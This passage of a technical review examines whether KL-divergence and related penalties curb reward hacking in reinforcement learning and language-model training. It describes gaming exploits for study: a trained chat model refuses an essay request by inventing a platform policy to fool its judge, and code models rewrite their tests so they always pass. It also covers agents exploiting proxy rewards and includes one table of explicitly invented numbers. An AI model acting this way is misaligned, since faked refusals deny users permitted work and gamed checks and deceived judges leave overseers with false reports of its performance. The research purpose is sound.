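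A coefficient of 0.5σ worked almost as well overall. At 0.1σ, the median in traffic was still good, but the runs varied so widely that some must have exploited the proxy. At 1σ, the glucose agent scored −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy, so a stronger penalty is not always safer. This pattern is visible only because the researchers published the true rewards for every coefficient. It comes from four tasks and would need testing on new ones before anyone relied on it.

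Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives a coefficient of σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. A coefficient of 0.2σ would therefore be right for a very accurate proxy, one with a correlation of about 0.98.

A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treats the true reward as unknown and trains against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. The resulting χ² penalty is similar, but its relative strength is √(1 − r²)/r, so it increases much more when the proxy is poor. For r = 0.2, the penalty would be 4.9σ instead of 0.98σ.

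It also slightly raises the guaranteed gain in true reward, from 0.125 to 0.14 in the previous section's example with a proxy improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. The paper reports better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. A worst-case return is a policy's return under the most damaging reward that fits the assumption, which may be far from the reward the designer intended.

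### Where the base policies came from

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted base policies like those that developers obtain through imitation, but they mostly cloned software:

| Task | Source of the base policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | A clone of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that approximates human driving |
| Pandemic | A clone of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used |
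| Glucose | A clone of an automatic insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers |
| Tomatoes | A policy trained on the true reward, with a 10 percent chance of a random action added |

Only the pandemic policy drew on real human decisions, and those were government strategies, not recordings of individuals acting moment by moment. The experiments are therefore a good test of staying close to a sensible policy, but a weaker one for staying close to a clone of human demonstrators.

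The difference matters because software of this kind is a convenient reference. An insulin controller designed to keep a patient healthy would not be expected to give too little insulin, and a standard driving formula is unlikely to park a car on a ramp. People sometimes take shortcuts, and a policy cloned from varied human behavior may allow too wide a range of actions. Either problem would weaken the penalty.

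The tomato policy is even more convenient because it was trained on the true reward, and a designer who could do that would not need the penalty. The agent can improve on this policy largely by dropping the random actions that the researchers added. Doing so raises both the proxy and the true reward, so the agent can improve without moving toward the sprinkler.

Carey used real human demonstrations without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a penalty, but most of their demonstrators were artificial. The driving studies described earlier combined recorded human driving with a KL penalty but didn't include a planted exploit with a known payoff.

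### When no coefficient works

A more basic difficulty is that the right coefficient may not exist. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four grid worlds. For each one they trained three policies:

- The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the world, from which the researchers had removed the exploit, and then stopped learning.
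- The exploiting policy trained on the proxy reward in the full version.
- The intended policy trained on the true reward in the full version.

They then asked whether any coefficient would give the intended policy a higher penalized score than the other two. The score was the proxy return minus the coefficient times the divergence from the frozen policy's occupancy measure.

Let J be a policy's proxy return and D its divergence from the frozen policy, with subscripts I, E and F for intended, exploiting and frozen. If the exploiting policy diverges more than the intended one, the coefficient λ has to satisfy

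$$\frac{J_E-J_I}{D_E-D_I} < \lambda < \frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}.$$

Between the lower and upper limits, the penalty is strong enough that the exploit scores lower than the intended policy, but weak enough that the intended policy still scores higher than the pretrained one.

Suppose the frozen policy earns a proxy return of 10, the intended policy 12 and the exploiting policy 20. If the intended policy has a divergence of 1, λ must be below 2 for it to score higher than the frozen policy. If the exploiting policy has a divergence of 3, λ must also be above 4 for the intended policy to score higher than the exploiting one, so no λ works. If the exploiting policy's divergence were 9, any λ between 1 and 2 would work. An exploit is hard to suppress when it earns a lot of extra reward for each unit of extra divergence.

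Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds, each giving a separately trained set of policies. They measured divergence with either KL or the square root of χ². Their policies came from estimates of each action's long-run value, so they also needed a rule for turning those estimates into probabilities. They used either softmax, which gives higher-valued actions more probability, or ε-greedy, which takes the highest-valued action except for a 5 percent chance of a random one. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which at least one coefficient worked.

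| Probability rule and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Box Moving, the agent should move a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut passes through a cell that reduces the agent's reward only if a supervisor is present, though the designer never wants the agent to take the shortcut. Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 per step, while a diamond earns 1.

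The best and worst results are consistent with the size of each exploit's reward. The best came in Absent Supervisor, where the exploit gains little because it only shortens the route. The worst came where flipping the switch makes a rock worth ten times as much as a diamond, and no coefficient worked there for any seed. The exact percentages are less reliable because they change greatly with the probability rule. In Box Moving, the success rate under KL is 0 percent with softmax and 40 percent with ε-greedy, even though both rules use the same value estimates.

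A success in this test also means only that some coefficient works for that seed, not that one coefficient works for all ten seeds or that a designer could find it.

### The disagreement over tomatoes

Opryshko and colleagues found a workable coefficient for tomato watering in at most 30 percent of seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with an occupancy penalty on a similar task and raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. The two teams used different reference policies and tested different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

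Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy had learned from the true reward in a world that contained the sprinkler. Without its random actions, the policy would have been close to what the designers wanted, so the agent had to change little. The frozen policy in the 2026 test had learned in a world without the bucket, and Opryshko and colleagues say that such policies transfer only imperfectly to the full version. A good policy may therefore have been farther from the frozen one, which would lower the highest penalty coefficient the designer could use.

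The 2026 test also did not train any agent with the penalty. It ranked three finished policies, and penalized training could produce a different one. An agent could move partway from the frozen policy toward the intended one and gain true reward, or it could move partway toward the exploit. A failure in this test therefore doesn't prove that penalized training would fail, nor does a success prove that it would be safe.

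Both results can be right, because an occupancy penalty can work well when the reference policy is already close to the intended one but may have no suitable strength when the agent still has a lot to learn. Most fine-tuning projects start with a lot to learn. VPT's early-game model, for example, could barely make a crafting table. But the test used small grid worlds and occupancy penalties, so it doesn't show how often VPT's forward KL between action probabilities would have the same problem.

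Opryshko and colleagues also proposed a rival method, and they tested it more fully than the penalty. They trained agents with their own method, but for the penalty they only calculated whether it could rank existing policies correctly. Their argument would be stronger if they had also trained agents with the penalty across a range of coefficients.

### Screening experience and correcting the reward

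The rival method checks each new experience before the agent learns from it. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and compares them using a scorer that reflects what the agent has learned to value so far. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it.

In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The agent also improved on the frozen policy, substantially so in the robot tasks. But the method needs initial data without exploits. In Tomato Watering, it also needed a world model unaffected by the bucket, which gave it information about the true state that the proxy lacked.

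Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably wouldn't stop the CoastRunners boat from going in circles. An agent that had already learned to value points for hitting targets would also value circling to collect more of them.

A simpler version learned a reward model from the initial data and never updated it. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, with no penalty on the policy and no screening of new experience. It failed where the reward model contained errors, and in Absent Supervisor it led to an exploit. Still, the result shows that a designer can sometimes freeze a reward model learned from safe behavior and leave the policy free to change.

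*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the reference policy to find errors in the proxy reward. The method trains an agent on the proxy, then collects preferences between the agent's episodes and the reference policy's. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, and repeats the process with the corrected reward.

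The correction stays near zero where the proxy matches the preferences. Where they differ, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse episode rather than raise the reward of the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known exploits involve a proxy that gives some behavior too much reward.

They accept that a KL penalty can produce a good policy when the reference policy performs well enough, but focus on cases where it doesn't. They use the reference policy as a comparison, so a mediocre one doesn't hold the agent back the way a penalty would. They report that the method matched or beat every alternative they tried on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks from the same source as Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. The preferences came from a mathematical model of human choice, so the experiments don't show how well the method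 would work with human judges who miss an exploit.

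## Language-model experiments that vary the penalty

Researchers can't write down the true reward for the quality of a chatbot's answers, as they can in a simulator, and having people judge every version of a model would be expensive, so they often use a stronger model in place of people. This gold-standard model labels examples, and a smaller model trained on those labels supplies the proxy reward. The gold-standard model then scores the policy trained on that reward. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the smaller model's errors.

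### Moving along a curve or raising it

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design in a study that much later work has followed. They optimized language models against proxy reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They then measured how the gold score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

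$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)},$$

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 25 nats, the curve would look like this:

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | Gain in gold score, as a share of the best gain |
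|---|---|
| 6.25 | 85% |
| 25 | 100% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 185 | 0% |
| 225 | −30% |

Suppose a run without a penalty ends at 185 nats, a run with one ends at 25, and both follow this curve. The penalized model ends up clearly better, but the unpenalized model was just as good when it passed 25 nats, and the designer could have stopped there. Comparing only the final scores would make the penalty look responsible for the difference, when it only slowed the policy's movement along the curve. A penalty that improved the curve itself would produce a higher gold score at the same divergence.

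*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. The researchers described the penalty's effect on the gold score as equivalent to early stopping. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether they had quantified this, because it was hard to judge from the charts. The lack of a measurable improvement doesn't prove that the penalty and early stopping are exactly equivalent.

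Early stopping can still prevent a lot of harm, but it is hard to know when to stop because there is usually no gold score outside an experiment to show where the peak is. Designers who use a penalty have a similar problem when choosing β.

Larger policies did better overall and gained less from training against a reward model. But the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence.

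*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as response length. A tighter limit may therefore change which exploit a model learns without preventing exploits altogether. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality, but overoptimization continued and may have worsened.

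### Four penalty strengths against one judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports experiments in which language models judged responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model. The researchers used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these smaller judges reasoned in writing before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained three chat models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

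With judges that didn't reason before scoring, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and declined later, but no judge prevented the decline.

To test the KL penalty, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the largest of these judges with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy exploited the judge similarly at every weight, which they consider consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding.

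The published comparison gives each policy's scores from the two judges, but not its distance from the original model. All five policies may have moved about equally far because the penalties were too weak, in which case a larger weight would be needed. Alternatively, the stronger penalties may have kept the policy closer to the original and it found an exploit anyway, in which case the penalty was a poor defense against this exploit.

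The KL penalties may have been weaker than their weights suggest. GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. If the KL term acts as reverse KL over whole responses, the best policy can multiply the probability of one response relative to another by e^(1/β) when the first scores one standard deviation higher. This factor is about 22,000 at a weight of 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at 0.01. As the responses become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, so even a small improvement in the judge's score can outweigh the penalty.

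The paper's text also reports that policies trained with penalty weights above 0.01 earned high scores from the training judge. That would mean even the two strongest penalties did not stop the policy from maximizing its reward. But weaker penalties should make high scores easier to earn, so the paper may have meant weights below 0.01.

### When the policy fools the gold judge

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept improving according to the gold judge, especially after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama policy had learned to deceive the judge.

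For example, when asked for a 350-word essay about habits for success, the model refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added text that appeared to mark the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy banning what the user had requested. The researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge failed to detect the trick even after they tried several changes to its instructions.

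The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2 percent. An exploit can therefore go undetected while the gold score rises if the gold model shares the training judge's weakness.

A judge's accuracy on existing responses also didn't predict how well it would hold up in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason before judging scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter judge that did scored 85.9. Yet gold scores collapsed for policies trained with the larger judge, while they rose for policies trained with the smaller one, partly through deception.

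The researchers tested the penalty only with judges that didn't reason before judging, and by default they trained without it. The original Llama model would probably almost never write a long refusal citing an invented policy, so a strong enough reverse-KL penalty should discourage such refusals. It is unknown whether a penalty that strong would still let the model improve.

### A penalty that stopped the collapse

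Laidlaw and colleagues found a large benefit from the penalty. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, then trained a language model with different penalties. The table gives the true reward for the coefficient that worked best:

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Base policy, no reinforcement learning | 16.37 | 0 |
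| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The model trained without a penalty lost 7.21 points relative to the base policy, while the one trained with the KL penalty gained 0.44. Nearly all of the penalty's benefit therefore came from preventing serious overoptimization. Laidlaw and colleagues emphasize that χ² did better than KL and varied less between runs. But the medians differ by only 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so the lower variation is the better argument for χ².

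They trained a policy directly on the true reward in the other four environments, but not in this one, because they found that a policy could also exploit the larger reward model that served as the true reward here. That model was evidently still more reliable than the proxy.

### Why the results differ

Laidlaw and colleagues' result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' because they asked different questions. Laidlaw's team compared models at the end of training, where a penalty can help just by keeping the policy from moving too far. Their main comparison doesn't include an unpenalized model stopped at its best point. If such a model had also scored about 16.8, the KL penalty would have helped no more than early stopping.

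This explanation doesn't account for the judge experiment, which also measured what happened over training and found little benefit. The choice of coefficient may explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues tried χ² coefficients spanning a factor of 10,000 and a still wider range for KL, then selected the coefficient with the highest true reward. The judge experiment covered a factor of 100 and found no weight that worked, but its sweep may have stopped before reaching a useful one.

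The reward scales also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues set their χ² coefficients relative to the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, which doesn't change during training. GRPO uses the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy, which can shrink. The same penalty weight can therefore constrain the policy strongly in one experiment and weakly in another.

Model size and training length seem less likely to explain the disagreement by themselves. Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes overoptimized by similar amounts, and in the judge experiment a larger judge only delayed the problem. Longer training gives a policy more time to find an exploit, but a strong enough penalty should still outweigh the reward from a rare exploit. A weak penalty may only delay the decline, so whether it appears to work can depend on when the researchers stop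 training.

### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo are among them. They warn that omitting it is riskier with reward models and language-model judges, and propose a penalty that doesn't hold the policy near its starting point:

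$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

Here φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply, so the penalty steers training toward flatter regions, where the reward changes less. The method estimates the penalty's effect with little computation by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient after a small shift in the weights.

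The argument for this assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. If a judge gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

In this formula, P is the probability that two sampled responses are within distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L limits how quickly the true reward can change, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. For example, if K is 3, Lδ is 0.5 and 10 percent of sampled pairs meet both conditions, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

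One experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. The gradient grew as the policy began exploiting the judge, and the true reward collapsed. Penalizing the gradient prevented this and produced a better model. The method also reportedly outperformed a KL penalty in several other settings. It achieved a higher win rate when a GPT model judged responses, and in mathematics it kept models from focusing too much on formatting.

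They also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the frozen reference policy with the current one. The resets led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards, and improved training on a summarization task. A moving reference can therefore do better than a fixed one, even though it could preserve an exploit the policy has already learned. Explicit gradient regularization improved the results further.

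The theory assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also doesn't rule out exploits in regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. A fake refusal that works in many different wordings might be such an exploit. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does, and they show that exploitation can be limited without a fixed reference policy.

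### When the penalty preserves an error

A penalty can also hold back improvement that would have removed an exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* shows this in a setting small enough to calculate every answer's probability exactly. A tiny language model answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing from 100 possible answers. The verifier, the program that checks the answers, accepts the correct answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer.

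A verifier may accept a particular wrong answer on just one problem. When the model gives that answer to another problem, the verifier rejects it, and training makes the answer less likely. Because the problems share the same network weights, the answer also becomes less likely on the problem where it would earn a reward. Training can therefore suppress the exploit without a penalty. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the other problems no longer had this effect.

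The KL penalty counteracts this effect. The verifier gives the correct answer and the accepted wrong answer the same reward, so the best policy under reverse KL keeps the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and the accepted wrong answer with probability 0.05. With β = 0.3, those probabilities rise to about 0.85 and 0.11, so the wrong answer becomes about twice as common even though the ratio is still eight to one.

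In the experiment, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten runs. It also stopped training from suppressing wrong answers that earned reward. The average share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 0.104 without the penalty, but stayed at the original model's level with it.

The outcome changes when the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, because training on other problems then no longer discourages that answer. At the standard learning rate, the final share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten runs, compared with about 0.13 at the start. At three times that learning rate, the average share rose by 0.60. A penalty that preserved the original ratio of wrong to correct rewarded answers would be useful here.

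The setting is very artificial. The network has 101,706 parameters, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the Llama model in the judge experiment. The researchers taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning instead of letting it discover them, and each answer is only two digits long. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can interfere with useful suppression, but not how often this happens in full-sized models, which the researchers leave to future work.

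### From single responses to long episodes

These experiments mostly reward one response to one prompt, so they don't test exploits that build up over many actions, like the repeated small underdoses in the simulated diabetes task.

The penalty's effect also depends on starting ability. A chat model can already answer most prompts reasonably well, so keeping it close to its original policy may limit its improvement only slightly. An equally restrictive penalty would limit a game or robot agent more if it still has most of its task to learn.

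In Minecraft, by contrast, early stopping could not have replaced the penalty, because VPT's unpenalized agent stalled too early to match the penalized agent at any stopping time. This does not contradict the language-model results, because the Minecraft score was the training reward, while Gao and colleagues measured improvement with a separate gold score.

The penalty coefficients do not carry over between VPT and the language-model experiments, because VPT used forward KL at each action, the language-model experiments mostly used reverse KL, and the two used rewards on different scales. When agents share weights across situations, training without a penalty might remove some of the reference policy's mistakes, but the multiplication experiment doesn't test this over long episodes.

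Game and robotics researchers have an advantage in finding exploits because they can often check the outcome directly (for example, whether a crafting table works or a nail is fully hammered in) without relying on a judge that the agent might learn to fool.

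## How to tell retention from exploit suppression

An agent trained with a KL penalty may exploit its reward less because the penalty for the exploit outweighs the reward from it, or because the penalty preserved a skill that yields more reward than the exploit. The agent may also exploit more, because retained skills let it do more. Comparing scores with and without the penalty doesn't separate these effects.

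### What a fair test needs

Researchers need a measure of the true reward that is not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking in language models, has an unusually simple one. A model can earn the proxy reward without the true reward only by editing a file, so a program can catch every exploit by comparing the files before and after training episodes.

The agent trained without the penalty must also find an exploit. Otherwise, a low exploit rate with the penalty isn't evidence that the penalty suppresses exploits. Researchers can plant an exploit, as Opryshko and colleagues did in a simulated reaching task by adding a one-time reward bonus of 50 for keeping the robot arm in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Random movement was unlikely to trigger the bonus, but an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found it.

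A designer wouldn't have the true reward, so they have to choose the penalty coefficient another way. One option is to choose it using one planted exploit and test it on another. The smallest coefficient that keeps training stable may not be enough to suppress exploits. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse, but treated reward hacking as a separate problem. The model sometimes left its reasoning blank, and with an added reward for length, it padded some responses with extra formatting tags.

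Each version of the agent needs its own tuned learning rate, because a shared rate may simply suit the penalized agent better. Video PreTraining (VPT) tuned the rate separately for its unpenalized agent. Researchers should choose every rate by the same rule, because a rate chosen for high proxy reward may also be the one that leads to the most exploitation.

The unpenalized agent's training should also be stopped at a good point. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their chatbot runs early based on training win rates. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 44.2 percent of the time without a KL penalty and 52.8 percent with one. This suggests that the penalty can do more than early stopping, although the same GPT model supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

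Finally, the agents must be equally competent. In *Countdown-Code*, all four remedies brought the exploit rate below 20 percent, and changing the prompts worked faster than penalizing tampering. But only penalizing tampering and removing exploits from the examples used before reinforcement learning preserved the model's legitimate performance well. A remedy can look good on exploit rate alone because it has made the model worse at everything.

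### When a weak agent looks well behaved

Forgetting creates the same problem. If removing the KL penalty causes an agent to forget how to smelt iron, the agent can't exploit a reward that depends on having iron. Its skill and exploit rate both fall, so the penalty appears to have encouraged exploitation.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed models that were at first too unskilled to cheat. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3.

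During about the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included real checks that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements, so the tests always passed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. Someone who stopped the experiment after 20 steps might have concluded that these models didn't exploit the reward.

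Low skill can also increase exploitation. Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, and tighter limits made the models return to cheating sooner. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. Forgetting could therefore hide an exploit that needs skill, or make an easy exploit, such as ghost crafting in Minecraft, more attractive by removing the legitimate alternative.

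Preventing an exploit can also preserve a skill. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2 percent of test problems after training without access to the tests, but only 1.2 percent after training with access. Wu and Tang removed the access for this measurement, so the model couldn't raise its score by cheating. A penalty that had prevented the exploit would have preserved this ability, and an experimenter who measured only final ability might have concluded that the penalty had prevented forgetting.

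Even when the reward is correct, researchers can disagree about whether a decline in accuracy is reward hacking or interference between skills. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a program checking its answers. On the categories that were hardest for the original model, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent by step 250, then slipped to 14.3 percent by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest categories kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues call this pattern a form of reward hacking because training concentrated on easy questions. But the model gained no reward by getting hard questions wrong, so interference between skills seems a better description.

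### Two rewards and three kinds of training

A factorial experiment can separate retention from exploit suppression. Researchers would train agents on every combination of two rewards, one faithful and one gameable, and three conditions: no penalty, a KL penalty, and a retention method that doesn't directly penalize unusual actions, such as EWC.

The two rewards should differ only in whether the exploit earns points. In Minecraft, the faithful version could give 4 points for the first iron pickaxe and nothing for later ones. The gameable version could give 4 points whenever an iron pickaxe enters the inventory, so an agent could drop its pickaxe and pick it up again for more reward.

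All six groups of agents would start from the same pretrained policy and use the same entropy bonus. After training, the researchers would measure skill with the exploit disabled and the exploit rate with it enabled, as Wu and Tang did. The table gives the predictions if the KL penalty only retains skills and if it only suppresses exploits, assuming that EWC retains skills without suppressing exploits.

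| Reward | Training | If KL only retains skills | If KL only suppresses exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No penalty | Skill falls | Skill stays high |
| Faithful | KL penalty | Skill stays high | Skill is no higher than without it |
| Faithful | EWC | Skill matches KL | Skill is no higher than without it |
| Gameable | No penalty | Skill falls; the exploit rate may rise or fall | Exploits are common and may erode skill |
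| Gameable | KL penalty | Skill stays high; exploits are as common as with EWC | Exploits are rare |
| Gameable | EWC | Skill stays high; exploits are as common as with KL | Exploits are as common as without a penalty |

If the KL penalty both preserves skill and suppresses exploits, KL and EWC agents should both keep their skill under the faithful reward, and KL agents should exploit the gameable reward less than equally skilled EWC agents. The retention test uses the faithful reward because exploits cannot cause a loss of skill there.

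Another control could keep the extra reward but make it harmless. Opryshko and colleagues built a version of Box Moving in which the agent can collect the bonus of 5 and still move the box upward. Their method allowed the agent to collect the bonus in this version, but not in the one where doing so interfered with the task. A KL penalty might discourage collecting the bonus in both versions, because it depends on how unusual the behavior is under the pretrained policy, not on whether it is harmful.

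At VPT's scale, the full experiment would take 108 days on the hardware that Baker and colleagues used, with three runs of each combination done one after another. A shorter task would make repeated runs practical.

### Why EWC is a cleaner control than replay cloning

Replay cloning retained skills better than EWC in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues. But it is a poor control here because it also penalizes departures from the pretrained policy's actions. If some of its stored states show a player holding a new iron pickaxe, it directly discourages the agent from throwing the pickaxe away. A low exploit rate could then come from the same kind of anchoring that the experiment is supposed to isolate.

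EWC penalizes changes to weights rather than unusual actions, so the agent can learn to throw its pickaxe down with little penalty if the weights it changes mattered little to its old behavior. EWC also limits how quickly the network changes, which helps control for the way the KL penalty slows early updates.

This still doesn't fully separate retention from exploit suppression. For small changes, EWC approximates replay cloning, so it indirectly ties behavior in old situations to the pretrained policy. It may also keep the agent close to that policy on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to divergence from the original policy on the new task, so a method that reduces forgetting might also reduce exploitation by keeping this divergence small.

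Researchers should therefore report every agent's divergence from the pretrained policy on the new task. If KL agents exploit less than equally skilled EWC agents, the difference probably understates the effect of anchoring, because EWC also anchors agents somewhat. If both groups exploit equally rarely, the reason could be retained skill or closeness to the pretrained policy.

It may also be hard to match the agents on skill. In NetHack, EWC's performance deteriorated after some training and ended well below kickstarting's. The researchers could compare saved versions of the agents that have the same skill, but one might have trained much longer and had more time to find the exploit. To show the effect of this difference, they could plot exploit rate against skill throughout training and also compare the agents after equal amounts of training.

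Another possible control is episodic memory, which keeps examples from pretraining in the store of experience the agent learns from, with no penalty on actions or weights. In Wołczyk and colleagues' robot task, it worked better than EWC but not as well as replay cloning. It requires an algorithm that learns from old experience, so they could not use it for their NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge agents.

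### A Minecraft example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run the iron-pickaxe experiment with the gameable reward and get the results below, which are invented. An episode counts as an exploit if the agent drops its pickaxe and picks it up to collect the reward again.

| Training | Made an iron pickaxe | Exploited the reward | Exploited it, among episodes with a pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
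| No penalty | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty | 80% | 10% | 12.5% |
| EWC | 80% | 30% | 37.5% |

The KL and EWC agents are equally good at making a pickaxe, but exploitation is 30 percent with EWC and 10 percent with KL, so the KL penalty appears to cut exploitation by two thirds. Comparing only the first two rows misleadingly suggests that the KL penalty increases exploitation from 0 to 10 percent, because the unpenalized agent hardly ever has a pickaxe to throw.

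Dividing by the number of episodes with a pickaxe doesn't fix the first comparison, because the unpenalized agent would make a pickaxe only about five times in 100 test episodes. An agent that used the exploit in 37.5 percent of its opportunities would have a 10 percent chance of never using it in five. More test episodes would reduce this uncertainty, but the agent also had few chances to discover the exploit during training. Starting some training episodes with a pickaxe in the inventory would give it more.

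Training the unpenalized agent on the faithful reward would help explain why it makes a pickaxe in only 5 percent of episodes under the exploitable reward. If it also succeeds in only 5 percent of episodes under the faithful reward, the exploit can't be what ruined its skill. If it succeeds in 80 percent, pursuing the exploit probably ruined the skill under the exploitable reward, and the penalty appeared to help retention because it prevented that pursuit.

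The researchers would also need several training runs for each row. Thousands of test episodes can establish how often one agent exploits its reward, but not how often training produces an agent like it.

### Published experiments close to this design

Ackermann and colleagues varied the reward and the penalty together. They trained two sizes of language model on school mathematics and scored the answers with either a rule-based checker or a language-model judge that the policy could exploit. The table gives the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

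| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

For the larger model, the KL penalty raised accuracy by 53.6 points when the judge supplied the reward and lowered it by 0.5 points when the checker did. This is good evidence for exploit suppression, because a penalty that mainly prevented ordinary forgetting should have helped with the checker too. The evidence from the smaller model is less persuasive, because its gain of 3.5 points with the judge is no larger than the variation between unpenalized runs.

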